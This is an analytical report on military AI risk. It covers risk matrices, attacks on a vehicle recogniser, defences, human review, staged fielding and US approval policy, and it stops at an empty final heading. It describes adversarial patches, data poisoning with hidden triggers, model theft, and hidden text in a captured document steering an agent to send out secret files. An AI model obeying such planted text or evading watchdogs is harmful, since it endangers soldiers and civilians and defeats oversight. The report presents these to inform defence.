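Risk matrices are popular because they are simple and colourful and need hardly any data, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

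The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. It treats risk as probability multiplied by impact. On a graph with impact along the bottom and probability up the side, all the points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a worse accident has to be less likely for the product to stay the same. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across them, and some points in a higher-rated cell can represent less risk than some points in a lower-rated one.

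The military matrix can rate a much smaller risk above a larger one because its "remote" level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. A fault with a 2-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss is remote and catastrophic, so it is rated serious, although the average loss is $20. Another fault with a 9-in-10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss is remote and critical, so it is rated only medium, although the average loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much.

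Cox found that the ranking can be worse than random when the severe risks tend to be the unlikely ones. Military AI may well fit this pattern, with many small misidentifications and a tiny chance of disaster.

Cox also derived rules for a sounder matrix. The military matrix follows one of them, that a top-rated cell must never touch a bottom-rated one. It breaks another, that every cell in the lowest probability row should have the lowest rating, because it rates an improbable catastrophe "medium". But that rule doesn't apply exactly, because Cox's proof, as Eight to Late presents it, uses even scales from 0 to 1, while the military levels rise roughly tenfold or more at a time. Rating an improbable catastrophe above "low" also seems sensible.

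Glen Alleman, commenting on the Eight to Late post, defended how crewed spaceflight programmes use risk matrices. They define every level in specific engineering terms, and a risk board gathers data on each risk before placing it in the matrix. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to start a discussion, but the method requires data that may not exist for a new targeting system.

### Enemies and copies

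The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, which covers a false alarm but not an enemy repainting tanks in order to kill people. Engineers can still put the attack in the matrix, but they can't calculate its probability by counting past accidents. The 1-in-500 chance of repainting in the table is a guess about what the enemy will decide to do.

If the brigade rates it improbable that an enemy will repaint tanks to fool the recogniser, and so leaves the weakness alone, an enemy who finds out has more reason to try. A better approach is to assume that the enemy will try and ask how much the attack would cost, how well it would work and how soon the brigade would notice. Repainting a tank is cheap, but finding a pattern that reliably fools the recogniser is harder unless the enemy has a copy to practise on.

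Another problem is that every unit has the same software. Suppose 100 brigades each run an independent 1 in 200 risk of a faulty update every month. There is a 39% chance that at least one of them has the fault in a given month, but almost no chance that they all do. If they share one update, there is a 0.5% chance that all 100 have the fault, and otherwise none does. An average of half a brigade a month is affected in both cases, and each brigade would give the fault the same rating. But the shared update can cause 4,000 extra deaths in one month, and an army may have no working version left to switch to.

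### Ranking uses instead of faults

Other frameworks mostly rank whole systems or uses. Swanson describes the Army's framework, which has three increasingly strong layers of protection. The first covers tools that would do limited damage if an enemy compromised them, and the third covers valuable models that the Army cannot allow to be compromised. This is a sensible way to allocate security, but it puts the most effort into protecting what the Army values. Under this framework, theft of the recogniser could rank near the top, while false alarms would matter mainly if they hindered the mission.

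The Pentagon's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (2023) asks teams to look for social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. This list could help a team notice that one strike on a bus might turn a whole district against the army. The team still has to decide how much that matters compared with a missed tank.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under the memorandum NSM-25 that sorted uses of AI in national security into tiers. It prohibited agencies from removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and from estimating a strike's civilian casualties in advance with AI that lacked rigorous testing and trained oversight. It required risk assessments, testing and monitoring for another tier, high-impact uses. The US government rescinded the framework in June 2026, and a newer presidential memorandum,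 NSPM-11, now sets policy.

Tiers avoid the need to estimate tiny probabilities, and a prohibition is easy to understand. But tiers can't rank the recogniser's four risks, because all four arise from the same use.

The UK's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, uses elements of both approaches. It requires teams to assess ethical risks alongside safety and legal ones, with closer scrutiny for the more serious cases. It also makes a named senior officer in each major part of the ministry answerable for responsible AI, so it is clearer who has to set the priorities. Officers may still disagree about which risk is worse.

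Browne and Bailey propose gates instead of a ranking. A system would have to meet a minimum standard for each of alignment with commanders' intent, evidence of reliability, governance, data, and user readiness, so excellent accuracy couldn't make up for untrained operators. They ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable when the software controls a lethal weapon or only when it makes recommendations. The artillery example suggests that even a recommendation can be dangerous when it leads straight to a strike.

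### How safe is safe enough?

A programme can use a ranking to decide which risks to deal with first, but not to decide when it has reduced them enough. Khlaaf and Myers West want a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act, and they think society should set it before engineers judge whether a system meets it. They rely on Starr, who proposed both the ceiling of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target at least a thousand times stricter.

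The recogniser's 10 deaths a month come to 120 a year. In a district of a million people, that would exceed Starr's ceiling even without counting deaths from other weapons. The comparison is crude, because Starr was writing about power stations in peacetime, but it gives a reason to act on false alarms regardless of the other three risks.

Safety engineers also use safety integrity levels, which set thresholds for how often an individual safeguard may fail when it is needed. At level 1, it may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and at level 4, between 0.001% and 0.01%. An analyst who lets through one false alarm in 20 would be at level 1. These levels are meant for engineered safety functions and apply only loosely to people, but they show how heavily the brigade relies on a weak safeguard.

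Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators should decide how many deaths are acceptable, and that technologists should only supply the estimates. They object to companies setting safety targets in terms such as "large-scale catastrophe" without numbers. They are right that a company selling a system shouldn't decide how dangerous it is allowed to be. But democratic approval protects people less well in war, because those most at risk often live in another country and can't vote on the threshold.

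### Rare catastrophes or frequent errors?

The hardest choice is whether to start with the risk of nuclear war or with mistakes like the one involving the tractor. This is a narrower version of the dispute about extinction, and both sides have good arguments.

One reason to deal with nuclear and escalation risks first is their scale. Suppose AI in a warning or command system adds a 1-in-2-million chance each month of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. That is an average of 50 deaths a month, five times as many as the recogniser's false alarms cause. Yet the military matrix would rate the false alarms high and the nuclear risk medium, because nuclear war is improbable. It also puts one death and 100 million deaths in the same severity category.

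Militaries can investigate and correct a targeting error before the next strike, but they may have no chance to correct an error that leads to a nuclear exchange. A nuclear warning system also looks for the rarest of targets, so nearly every alarm will be false. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Replacing that judgment with software, or training officers to trust the software, could remove the last check against a false alarm.

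The case for dealing with targeting errors first is that they already kill people and engineers can measure them. A few hundred trials can reveal a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a new trial can show whether a repair worked. Nobody can test an estimate of the chance of nuclear war this way. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, the risk would outrank false alarms that kill 10 people a month at any monthly chance above 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, ruling out a chance that high would take about 30 million months without a war, so someone can justify either ranking by choosing a probability that supports it.

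The AI Now Institute says that future autonomous weapons may be built on today's targeting systems, so armies should deal with current failures before less predictable behaviour appears. It suggests a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide enough assurance. Correcting outdated records and reducing staff's overtrust in the system could also make a nuclear warning system safer, since it would depend on records and people.

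Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk helps to explain the disagreement. Societal risk is the chance of one event with many deaths, and individual risk is a single person's chance of dying in a year. People who put nuclear war first are mostly concerned with societal risk. For a farmer who drives a tractor past the brigade every day, false alarms may be a far larger individual risk than nuclear war.

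The two sides' priorities compete less than these calculations suggest, because they mostly need different resources. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons requires a rule, which a state can adopt without estimating the probability of war. Reducing false alarms requires test vehicles, analysts and months of work. It makes sense to adopt the nuclear rule at once and spend most of the testing time on targeting errors. AI that supplies nuclear warnings or advice is harder to deal with. A rule about the launch decision doesn't cover it, so it deserves testing time even if its failure rate looks tiny.

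### How the order of the four risks changes

For the vehicle recogniser, false alarms come first under the original assumptions. Other reasonable assumptions produce a different order.

| Assumption | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Average deaths in one brigade, as in the earlier table | False alarms, faulty update, repainting, theft |
| A stolen copy gives the enemy an even chance of finding a pattern that works | False alarms, theft, faulty update, repainting |
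| The enemy already has a pattern and uses it every month | Repainting, false alarms, faulty update, theft |
| The worst possible month across 100 brigades with the same software | Repainting, faulty update, false alarms, theft |
| The recogniser only shows analysts where to look | Repainting first, while the others mostly waste time or money |

Theft moves up the most in the second row. The matrix lists it as a $500,000 loss, but there is a 1-in-20 chance of theft each month, followed by an even chance of an attack that kills 50 soldiers, which comes to 1.25 expected deaths a month. Rating each risk separately hides this, because most of the harm from the theft appears later under repainting.

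In the fourth row, the enemy is assumed to repaint along the whole front at once, which kills 5,000 soldiers. A faulty update causes 4,000 extra deaths, and false alarms cause 1,000. An army that most wants to avoid one disastrous month could reasonably rank the risks in this order, even though the average month looks very different.

A single brigade should deal with false alarms first unless the monthly chance of a successful repainting attack reaches about one in five. If analysts tend to repeat the software's mistakes, wrong strikes could rise from five a month towards 99, and false alarms would remain the first priority even if repainting succeeded every month. The brigade should therefore start by checking how independent its analysts are of the software, and it should review the ranking of risks whenever the enemy captures a drone.

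## Which measures reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Safety engineers prefer measures that still work when people are tired, hurried or mistaken. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard, ranks measures accordingly. Engineers should first try to change the design to remove a hazard or at least reduce its risk. If that isn't enough, they add safeguards such as interlocks, then warnings, and only then signs, procedures and training. They must apply the same process to the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on a reference site about US defence procurement.

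The standard also advises against relying on procedures and training alone to control hazards that could kill. This is awkward for military AI, because armed forces usually promise that a person will check the output, and that check is often only a procedure.

### Removing the hazard

The brigade with the armoured-vehicle recogniser could remove the worst hazard by not using the software to direct artillery. If analysts use it only to decide where to look, a false alarm mostly wastes their time. This is slower, though, and a tank may drive away while they look for it by other means.

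The brigade could also restrict where it uses the software. With one target among every 100 vehicles and a false-flag rate of 1%, about half the alarms are wrong. On a road closed to civilians, where perhaps half the vehicles are targets, 99% of the alarms would be right. Retraining could not achieve as much for so little money, but the brigade would have no help from the software on open roads.

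Developers can also protect secrets by deciding carefully when to train on classified data and how much of it to use, as Starck and colleagues recommend. A model that wasn't trained on secret pictures of an enemy's new weapon can't reveal that those pictures exist, but it may fail to recognise the weapon.

### Knowing where the data came from

An army can make poisoned or one-sided training data easier to find by recording where each item came from and who labelled it. Starck and colleagues prefer record-keeping rules like these to inspecting the images in detail, which would take too much time. Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials", a file that would accompany each model and describe its training and test data, how the developers produced it, any ready-made models and software inside it, the results of attack tests, and the government's legal rights. If an army learned that an enemy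 had infiltrated a labelling firm, it could look up which models used the firm's labels.

Courtney expects such demands to cause friction with some companies, and acknowledges giving no cost estimates for the wider plan. No one has measured how many attacks good records would prevent. Such records would not stop the enemy that paints red stars on its tanks, because the pictures would be genuine and every entry in the file correct.

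Spot checks can find some of what the records miss. If 1% of the pictures are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If an enemy altered 250 pictures in a collection of a million, the same chance would require a sample of about 12,000. At ten seconds a picture, that is 33 hours of work, which seems reasonable for a weapon. But the checker has to recognise a bad picture on sight. A tank labelled as a lorry is easy to spot, but a small mark that acts as a hidden trigger may not be. Buyers usually can't sample a commercial language model's training text at all, because the company keeps it private.

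### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, a program searches for small changes to each training picture that make the model fail. The developers add the altered pictures, with the right labels, to the training data and continue training until the model labels more of them correctly.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 models hardened in this way, published between 2018 and 2024. The attacks could change every pixel, but only slightly. The table gives averages, and its last column compares the hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design.

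| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 with a weaker type of attack | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best hardened models do better. In Bunzel's data, the most robust model on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right and 75.3% under attack, while the best unhardened model gets 99.5% of ordinary pictures right. *Auto-ART* (2026), using a March 2026 copy of the public leaderboard, reports 93.3% and 70.7% for another leading model. On ImageNet, one of the stronger hardened models scores 79.1% and 53.1%, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Hardening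 helps a lot, since an unprotected model gets almost nothing right under such attacks, but a targeting system that fails on a quarter to a half of manipulated pictures is not secure.

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that these defences stop known attacks but are not effective against new ones. They also warned that too much of this training could help an outsider work out which attacks and data the developers had used.

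Armies have more reason to worry about printed patches than about tiny changes to every pixel. In *ARMOR* (unrelated to the similarly named benchmark on military doctrine), Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper defence on aerial pictures of cars, with fewer than 1,000 pictures for training. They first trained a recogniser in the usual way. Then they trained it on pictures in which everything except the cars was blacked out and the cars were partly covered with patches of random colours, so that it had to rely on the rest of each car. Finally, they added the original pictures back in, because otherwise the model might have learned that anything not black is a car.

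The recogniser's confidence on cars without patches stayed above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the benefit. This is the most relevant result for the vehicle recogniser, though the main experiments used a fixed camera above a street and the attacker could put only one patch on the car's roof. Wang and colleagues also report drawbacks of some other defences. One reduced a recogniser's ordinary score by 36%, and another has to run the model thousands of times for each video frame, which is far too much computation for a small drone.

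Hardening can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. If it raised the recogniser's false-flag rate from 1% to 2%, the brigade in the earlier example would get 99 more false alarms a month, of which about five would get past the analysts and lead to ten deaths. A successful repainting attack would kill 50 soldiers. Even if hardening stopped every such attack, it would save lives overall only if the enemy would otherwise succeed in more than one month in five. A defence that didn't reduce ordinary accuracy would be worth having at any level of threat, so the brigade should measure the loss of accuracy on its own vehicles before deciding.

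### A second sensor and the option to abstain

A second sensor can be a much stronger safeguard if it fails for different reasons than the first. An inflatable tank may look real on camera but has no hot engine for an infrared sensor to detect. Suppose the brigade adds a second recogniser that uses another sensor and is just as accurate, and the system raises an alarm only when both agree. If their errors are independent, false alarms among 10,000 vehicles fall from 99 to about one, but the system finds only 90 of the 100 targets instead of 95.

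Having sensors that make independent errors matters more than the accuracy of either one. If half of the camera's false alarms come from farm machinery that also fools the second sensor, about 50 remain. Requiring agreement also makes hiding easier, since the enemy has to defeat only one sensor. The cheap reflectors that confused a radar recogniser in RAND's simulation would then be enough to hide a target, even if the camera worked perfectly. The second sensor also adds weight and uses power. There seems to be no public trial showing how much requiring agreement between two sensors helps a military recogniser.

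Woo and Lee suggest a cheaper check, comparing successive video frames to look for abnormal patterns on vehicles, but they didn't test it. If a car vanishes from the software's output for two seconds while the road around it stays the same, that is worth checking. Richard and colleagues recommend buying language models from different suppliers to avoid shared faults. An army that does this has to test and maintain each model.

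A model can also abstain by passing an unfamiliar picture to a person instead of labelling it. This would help with the desert-trained recogniser in the forest, but the software must first detect that the picture is unfamiliar. In 2023 the National Academies judged that AI models could not do this reliably.

Even a fairly good detector of unfamiliar pictures creates a lot of work. Suppose it sends analysts 80% of the unfamiliar pictures and, by mistake, 10% of the ordinary ones. If 500 of the month's 10,000 vehicles look unfamiliar, the analysts receive 1,350 extra pictures, compared with fewer than 200 alarms before, and the detector still misses 100 unfamiliar vehicles. In a forest, where every picture is unfamiliar, they would receive 8,000. That sudden rise would at least warn the brigade that it was using the software in conditions where nobody had tested it. A jammed drone cannot send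 pictures to an analyst, so it has to hold its fire when its software abstains.

### Limits on queries, actions and access

Restricting access to a model's inputs and outputs makes it harder to copy the model or find out what data it was trained on. Starck and colleagues suggest showing outputs only to authorised users and keeping strict track of devices that carry the software, such as drones and smart goggles. Designers can also hide the model's confidence scores or limit the number of requests. But as Starck and colleagues acknowledge, a mission may need many requests and detailed scores. A drone may have to examine 30 frames a second, so a limit low enough to hinder an enemy studying the model would also prevent the drone from processing its video.

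The benefit of hiding the model's scores is also modest, since attackers who knew nothing about the model still ruined its accuracy in RAND's digital test. Removing the scores from the drone but keeping them on a secure screen at headquarters seems a sensible compromise, since the analysts lose nothing.

Operating limits are more useful if software enforces them. The National Academies describe a watchdog, a separate program that compares the system's output with fixed limits and takes control if the output exceeds them. For the brigade, it could block any fire order outside the agreed area, at night, or based on a picture more than two minutes old. Engineers can test a short list of rules far more thoroughly than a trained model, and the rules don't change when someone updates the model.

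The watchdog needs the drone's position to work, though, and jamming can block it. If the drone then stops attacking, the enemy can disable it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the limit fails when no operator is watching. Stopping is the better default for a weapon, and commanders should count the lost missions as a drawback of the measure.

A rule-checking program does the same job for an AI agent. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers prove beforehand that a set of rules is sound, so the program only has to make a quick comparison for each action. This keeps the delay small, but researchers have tested these checkers only in a narrow range of conditions.

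Isolation limits the damage when other measures fail. Hidden text in a captured document can make an agent send secret files to the enemy only if the agent reads the document, can open the files and can send messages outside. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack, even if the model would have followed the hidden instructions. An agent that estimates fuel, for example, doesn't need to send outside email. The isolation has to be physical or built into the network, because a model that has been told it is offline may still be connected, as Anthropic's break-ins showed.

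The National Academies recommend dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. They also recommend zero trust, which means making every user, device and program prove that it has permission for what it does. In 2023 the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its office networks. Separating training data from operational networks makes it slower to retrain a model on fresh data from the field, but some of that delay is useful because the enemy may have influenced the data.

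Isolation has the strongest case among the technical measures for agents because it doesn't depend on predicting how the model will behave, though its benefit is hard to quantify.

### What a human reviewer needs

Starck and colleagues conclude that a human must remain in the loop wherever armies use AI, and they offer this as one protection against evasion. This protection is weak if the reviewer sees only what the software flags. To catch a repainted tank that the software missed, someone would also have to watch the raw video, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

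A reviewer with enough time is better placed to stop false alarms. Richard and colleagues reviewed research on people who supervise remote vehicles and other automated systems. They found that the time available was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. More automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

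Analysts won't follow an instruction to take enough time over each check when they are busy. If a proper check takes ten minutes, four analysts working eight hours each can complete 192 a day. If the software raises 400 alarms, they must either spend under five minutes on each check or leave 208 alarms waiting. Programming the software to hold back those 208 turns the instruction into an engineered safeguard, but some real targets will escape as a result.

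More time to review a target helps only if the reviewer has independent information. A planner could have studied the outdated record for the Minab school for an hour and learned nothing new, but a recent photograph might have quickly shown that the record was outdated. The reviewer should therefore get a source that the software didn't use and, where possible, make a first judgment before seeing the software's answer.

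Reviewers also need the authority to reject recommendations. If an officer has to prove that the software is wrong before stopping a strike, most doubtful strikes will go ahead. Richard and colleagues point out that when staff approve almost every recommendation, the system is effectively making the decisions. They recommend recording each rejection and the reasons for it. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show that the system has taken over, because a very accurate system would also have one.

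The brigade can measure how many false alarms its analysts catch by planting known ones in an exercise. Suppose they catch 30 of 40. That is 75%, not the 95% in the assurance case, and at that rate about 25 of the 99 false alarms a month would get through instead of five. The exercise takes staff time, but it tests the safeguard that everything else depends on.

The evidence on better screens is mixed. In Richard and colleagues' review, showing people more about how a system works tended to improve their awareness and performance, but some displays added to their mental workload. In some tasks, showing uncertainty helped people rely on machines more appropriately. Explanations were often not enough, and could make people trust a wrong suggestion more by making it sound plausible.

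An article in Small Wars Journal proposes displays that show how old the sensor data are and how reliable the confidence score is. Its example is a score of 92% plus or minus 15%, but that range extends to 107%, which is impossible. It would be clearer to show that, in similar conditions, 77 of the last 100 such alarms were right. The article also calls for exercises in which the AI gives plausible but flawed advice. Both ideas are sensible, but the article cites no trial of either, and there seems to be no public trial of them with officers who approve real targets.

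### Fielding in stages

After testing, a brigade can introduce the recogniser in stages. It first runs the software alongside its usual procedure without acting on the output, then lets it guide analysts, and only then uses it to direct artillery fire. Each stage needs a pass mark set in advance so that the brigade doesn't move on out of impatience. This delays the benefit, but the brigade learns how the software copes with local roads and weather while mistakes are still harmless.

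The same approach works for updates. In the earlier example, a faulty update shared by 100 brigades caused 4,000 extra deaths in a month. If two brigades tried it first for a month, it would cause at most 80. The number would probably be much lower, because alarms would jump from about six a day to 20 and the staff would notice within days. But the other 98 brigades would keep using the old version for another month, which could be worse than updating them all at once if the enemy is already exploiting a flaw in it.

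Counting alarms won't reveal every fault. If the update makes the recogniser miss 10% of targets instead of 5%, the monthly total falls from 194 to 189, a drop too small to distinguish from normal variation. To detect such a fault, the brigade could drive vehicles of the target type past its own drones and count how many the recogniser finds.

Courtney recommends automatic monitoring of all fielded AI, quarterly joint test reviews for the Pentagon's priority projects, and annual reviews of each assurance case. These reviews are too infrequent for software that changes monthly, which could go through three versions between quarterly reviews. It would be better to review a system whenever its model, tools or use changes. For agents, Richard and colleagues cite a monitor that detected unusual behaviour, including changes of goal, faster than fixed thresholds did. That result is encouraging,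 but it does not come from a military headquarters.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on what it finds. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends that commanders know in advance who may switch the software off, how to carry on without it, and how to preserve the records for investigators. Carrying on without it may be the hardest, because units no longer have the large staffs that once did Maven's work. A unit that switched Maven off would have to return to an earlier version of the software or strike far fewer targets, and it should practise both.

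Agents are harder to roll back than recognisers because a false belief may already have spread to other agents' memories and plans. Restoring everything from an old copy removes the error but, as Richard and colleagues note, also discards what the system has learned since.

After each update, engineers can rerun the recogniser on every stored test picture, including those it once got wrong. This is cheap and should be automatic. They need to repeat flight trials only when a change could affect the result, such as a new camera or a new use. If someone adds an agent to a team of agents, Richard and colleagues think testers should reopen the assurance case for the whole team.

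### Three published agendas

Starck and colleagues (2022) match a remedy to each class of attack: rules for data against poisoning, testing with known attacks against evasion, and control of access and classified data against copying and inference. The article explains clearly what an attacker needs, which helps in choosing a defence. But it relies heavily on policies and human oversight, which safety engineers rank lowest among protective measures, and it predates military chatbots.

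Small Wars Journal has four measures, aimed mainly at preventing strikes on friendly forces:

- Red teams look for blind spots, such as allies who drive Soviet-built tanks, and have the power to block fielding.
- Simulations include a wide range of allied vehicles, damaged sensors and broken communications.
- Contracts require records of data origin and measurements of robustness under attack.
- Commanders have clear authority to switch a system off in the field.

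This agenda covers more of a system's life and would turn good intentions into requirements for suppliers. But its focus on friendly fire leaves a gap. A simulation with allied tanks won't show how the software treats civilian vehicles, such as tractors and school buses, unless someone adds them.

Khlaaf and Myers West want armed forces to keep their established safety standards instead of adopting the AI industry's substitutes. They object to general tests of a model's abilities and point to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They also consider red teaming, as AI companies practise it, a weak substitute for engineering tests, because testers look for harmful outputs without defining the setting in which harm would occur.

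Small Wars Journal puts red teams first, which conflicts less than it seems to with Khlaaf and Myers West's position. They accept stress testing, and a team that attacks one targeting system, with a stated use and a list of vehicles it must tell apart, is doing something close to that. Courtney adds that performance tests and security work run on separate tracks, so a model could pass its performance tests and remain easy to attack. Requiring attack tests while engineers are still testing the model on its own would find the problem when retraining is cheapest.

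The argument for established standards is strongest for risk thresholds and hazard analysis, which work for any dangerous machine. It is weaker for software, because reviewing code reveals little about a trained model. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that agreeing on tolerable risks can take years or decades. An army that is fielding systems now needs a provisional limit on risk.

None of the three agendas measures how much its remedies reduce harm or what they cost, so none can show which to buy first.

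### An order of work

The agenda below combines these proposals and schedules each step for when it is cheapest. "Calculation" means that the benefit follows from arithmetic like that above, if the assumptions hold.

| When | Step | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | Choose the narrowest use that meets the need | Less speed or reach | Calculation |
| Before the contract | Set a limit on wrongful deaths | Hard political argument | Judgment, with precedents in nuclear power |
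| Before the contract | Require data records, logs and the right to test | Friction with suppliers | Judgment |
| Before testing | Spot-check the training data | Days of work | Calculation, but weak against subtle triggers |
| Before testing | Harden the model if attacks are likely enough | Often several points of ordinary accuracy | Measured, mostly on civilian pictures |
| Before testing | Build in operating limits and isolate agents | Lost missions, slower updates | Established engineering, little measurement on military AI |
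| Before fielding | Attack the complete system | Scarce experts and time | Published attacks show the need, but the benefit is unmeasured |
| Before fielding | Plant errors to test the reviewers, and cap their workload | Staff time, some escaped targets | Research on other automated systems |
| Before fielding | Run the system without acting on it | Delay | Judgment |
| After fielding | Give updates to a few units first | Later repairs for the rest | Calculation |
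| After fielding | Monitor false alarms and missed targets | Vehicles and staff | Calculation |
| After fielding | Practise switching off and going back | Training time | Judgment |
| After fielding | Retest after every relevant change | Computing time, some new trials | Strong reasoning, no measured saving of lives |

The steps near the top do most to remove hazards, but a brigade can take few of them itself. By the time the brigade receives the recogniser, a procurement office has signed the contract and a company has trained the model. The brigade can still limit which roads it uses the software on, plant errors for its analysts to catch, and refuse to connect the alarms to the guns.

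## Who decides that a system is ready, and does checking it cost too much time?

In the US military, different people judge whether an AI system is lawful, safe, effective and secure, and no single official declares it ready. Some software reaches units without going through all of these checks. Since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have tried to speed up the process, partly by cutting the staff who oversee testing.

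### The US path to approval

The best-known check is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 to reduce the risk of these weapons attacking unintended targets. Its list of possible causes includes human error, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

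The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer may do that by choosing where and when to launch the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must examine the weapon again.

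*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that this review is separate from legal review and from testing, although people use "review" for all three. The table also includes acceptance of safety risks and the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network.

| Check | Question | Who decides | Required by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Could troops use the weapon lawfully? | Military lawyers | Policy, since 1974 |
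| Directive 3000.09 review | Does an autonomous weapon meet the Pentagon's policy? | Three senior officials | Policy |
| Operational test | Does it work in realistic conditions? | The services' testers, under an independent office | Law for major weapons, mostly policy for the rest |
| Safety review | Is the remaining accident risk acceptable? | The programme manager or someone more senior | Policy |
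| Authorisation to operate | Is it secure enough for the network? | The official responsible for the network | Law and policy |

The Maven Smart System recommends targets but doesn't attack them, so the directive's review doesn't cover it, even if planners accept nearly every recommendation. To close this gap, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

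The proposal makes sense for software whose suggestions lead straight to a strike. But three senior officials couldn't review every monthly update to Maven, so they would have to approve a range of permitted changes and leave the rest to testers.

Outsiders can't judge how well the existing reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. It was hardly more open three years later, judging by DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

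### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He argued in a memo that the office duplicated other work and did things the law didn't require. The services still run the tests, but the office now has fewer people to develop procedures for testing generative AI, which its 2024 manual excludes until those procedures mature.

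In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means that a model behaves as its makers and users intend.) Under the strategy, a main criterion for choosing suppliers is whether they deliver new models within 30 days of public release. A company that spends two months on testing would therefore be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

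The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Most of the checks in the table rest at least partly on policy, so the board could formally waive all or part of them. There seems to be no public record of what it has waived, so its actual effect on testing is unknown.

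Programme leaders must report on speed every month, and the AI office ranks projects by speed and impact. The strategy does not require a separate measure of errors or harm to civilians. A good measure of "mission impact" might include both, but a manager under pressure could easily leave them out.

Congress has moved in the other direction. Besides the framework for assessing AI models that Courtney describes, its defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The same section covers legal reviews of autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Notification doesn't stop a weapon, but it makes it harder for the Pentagon to keep granting waivers in secret.

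President Trump then signed a memorandum on national security AI on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its demanding definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was designed for. The desert-trained vehicle recogniser would not meet that definition, because it would perform poorly in forests.

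The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) doubted in a letter that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, such as friendly fire, and that the United States might lose access to foreign bases as a result. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a modest update of the directive's definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

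No revised directive seems to be public. Wood and Hamilton still described the existing review as current on 23 September, 20 days after the deadline. Standard test methods for national security AI were due on 3 October. They don't seem to be public either, so a company building a military agent still has no published standard to test against. Officials may have met the October deadline anyway, because the memorandum only requires them to submit the methods to the White House for review, and parts of the methods may be classified.

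Both chambers of Congress have drafted further rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill was not yet law in early December.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone projects, and wants it operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't grant the command the powers it needs, the defence secretary can delegate existing ones, according to the memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadlines in the article cover a commander, careers in robotics and talks about purchasing powers, but not test standards, so it is unclear who will decide that the new command's drones are ready.

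### What GAO found in October 2026

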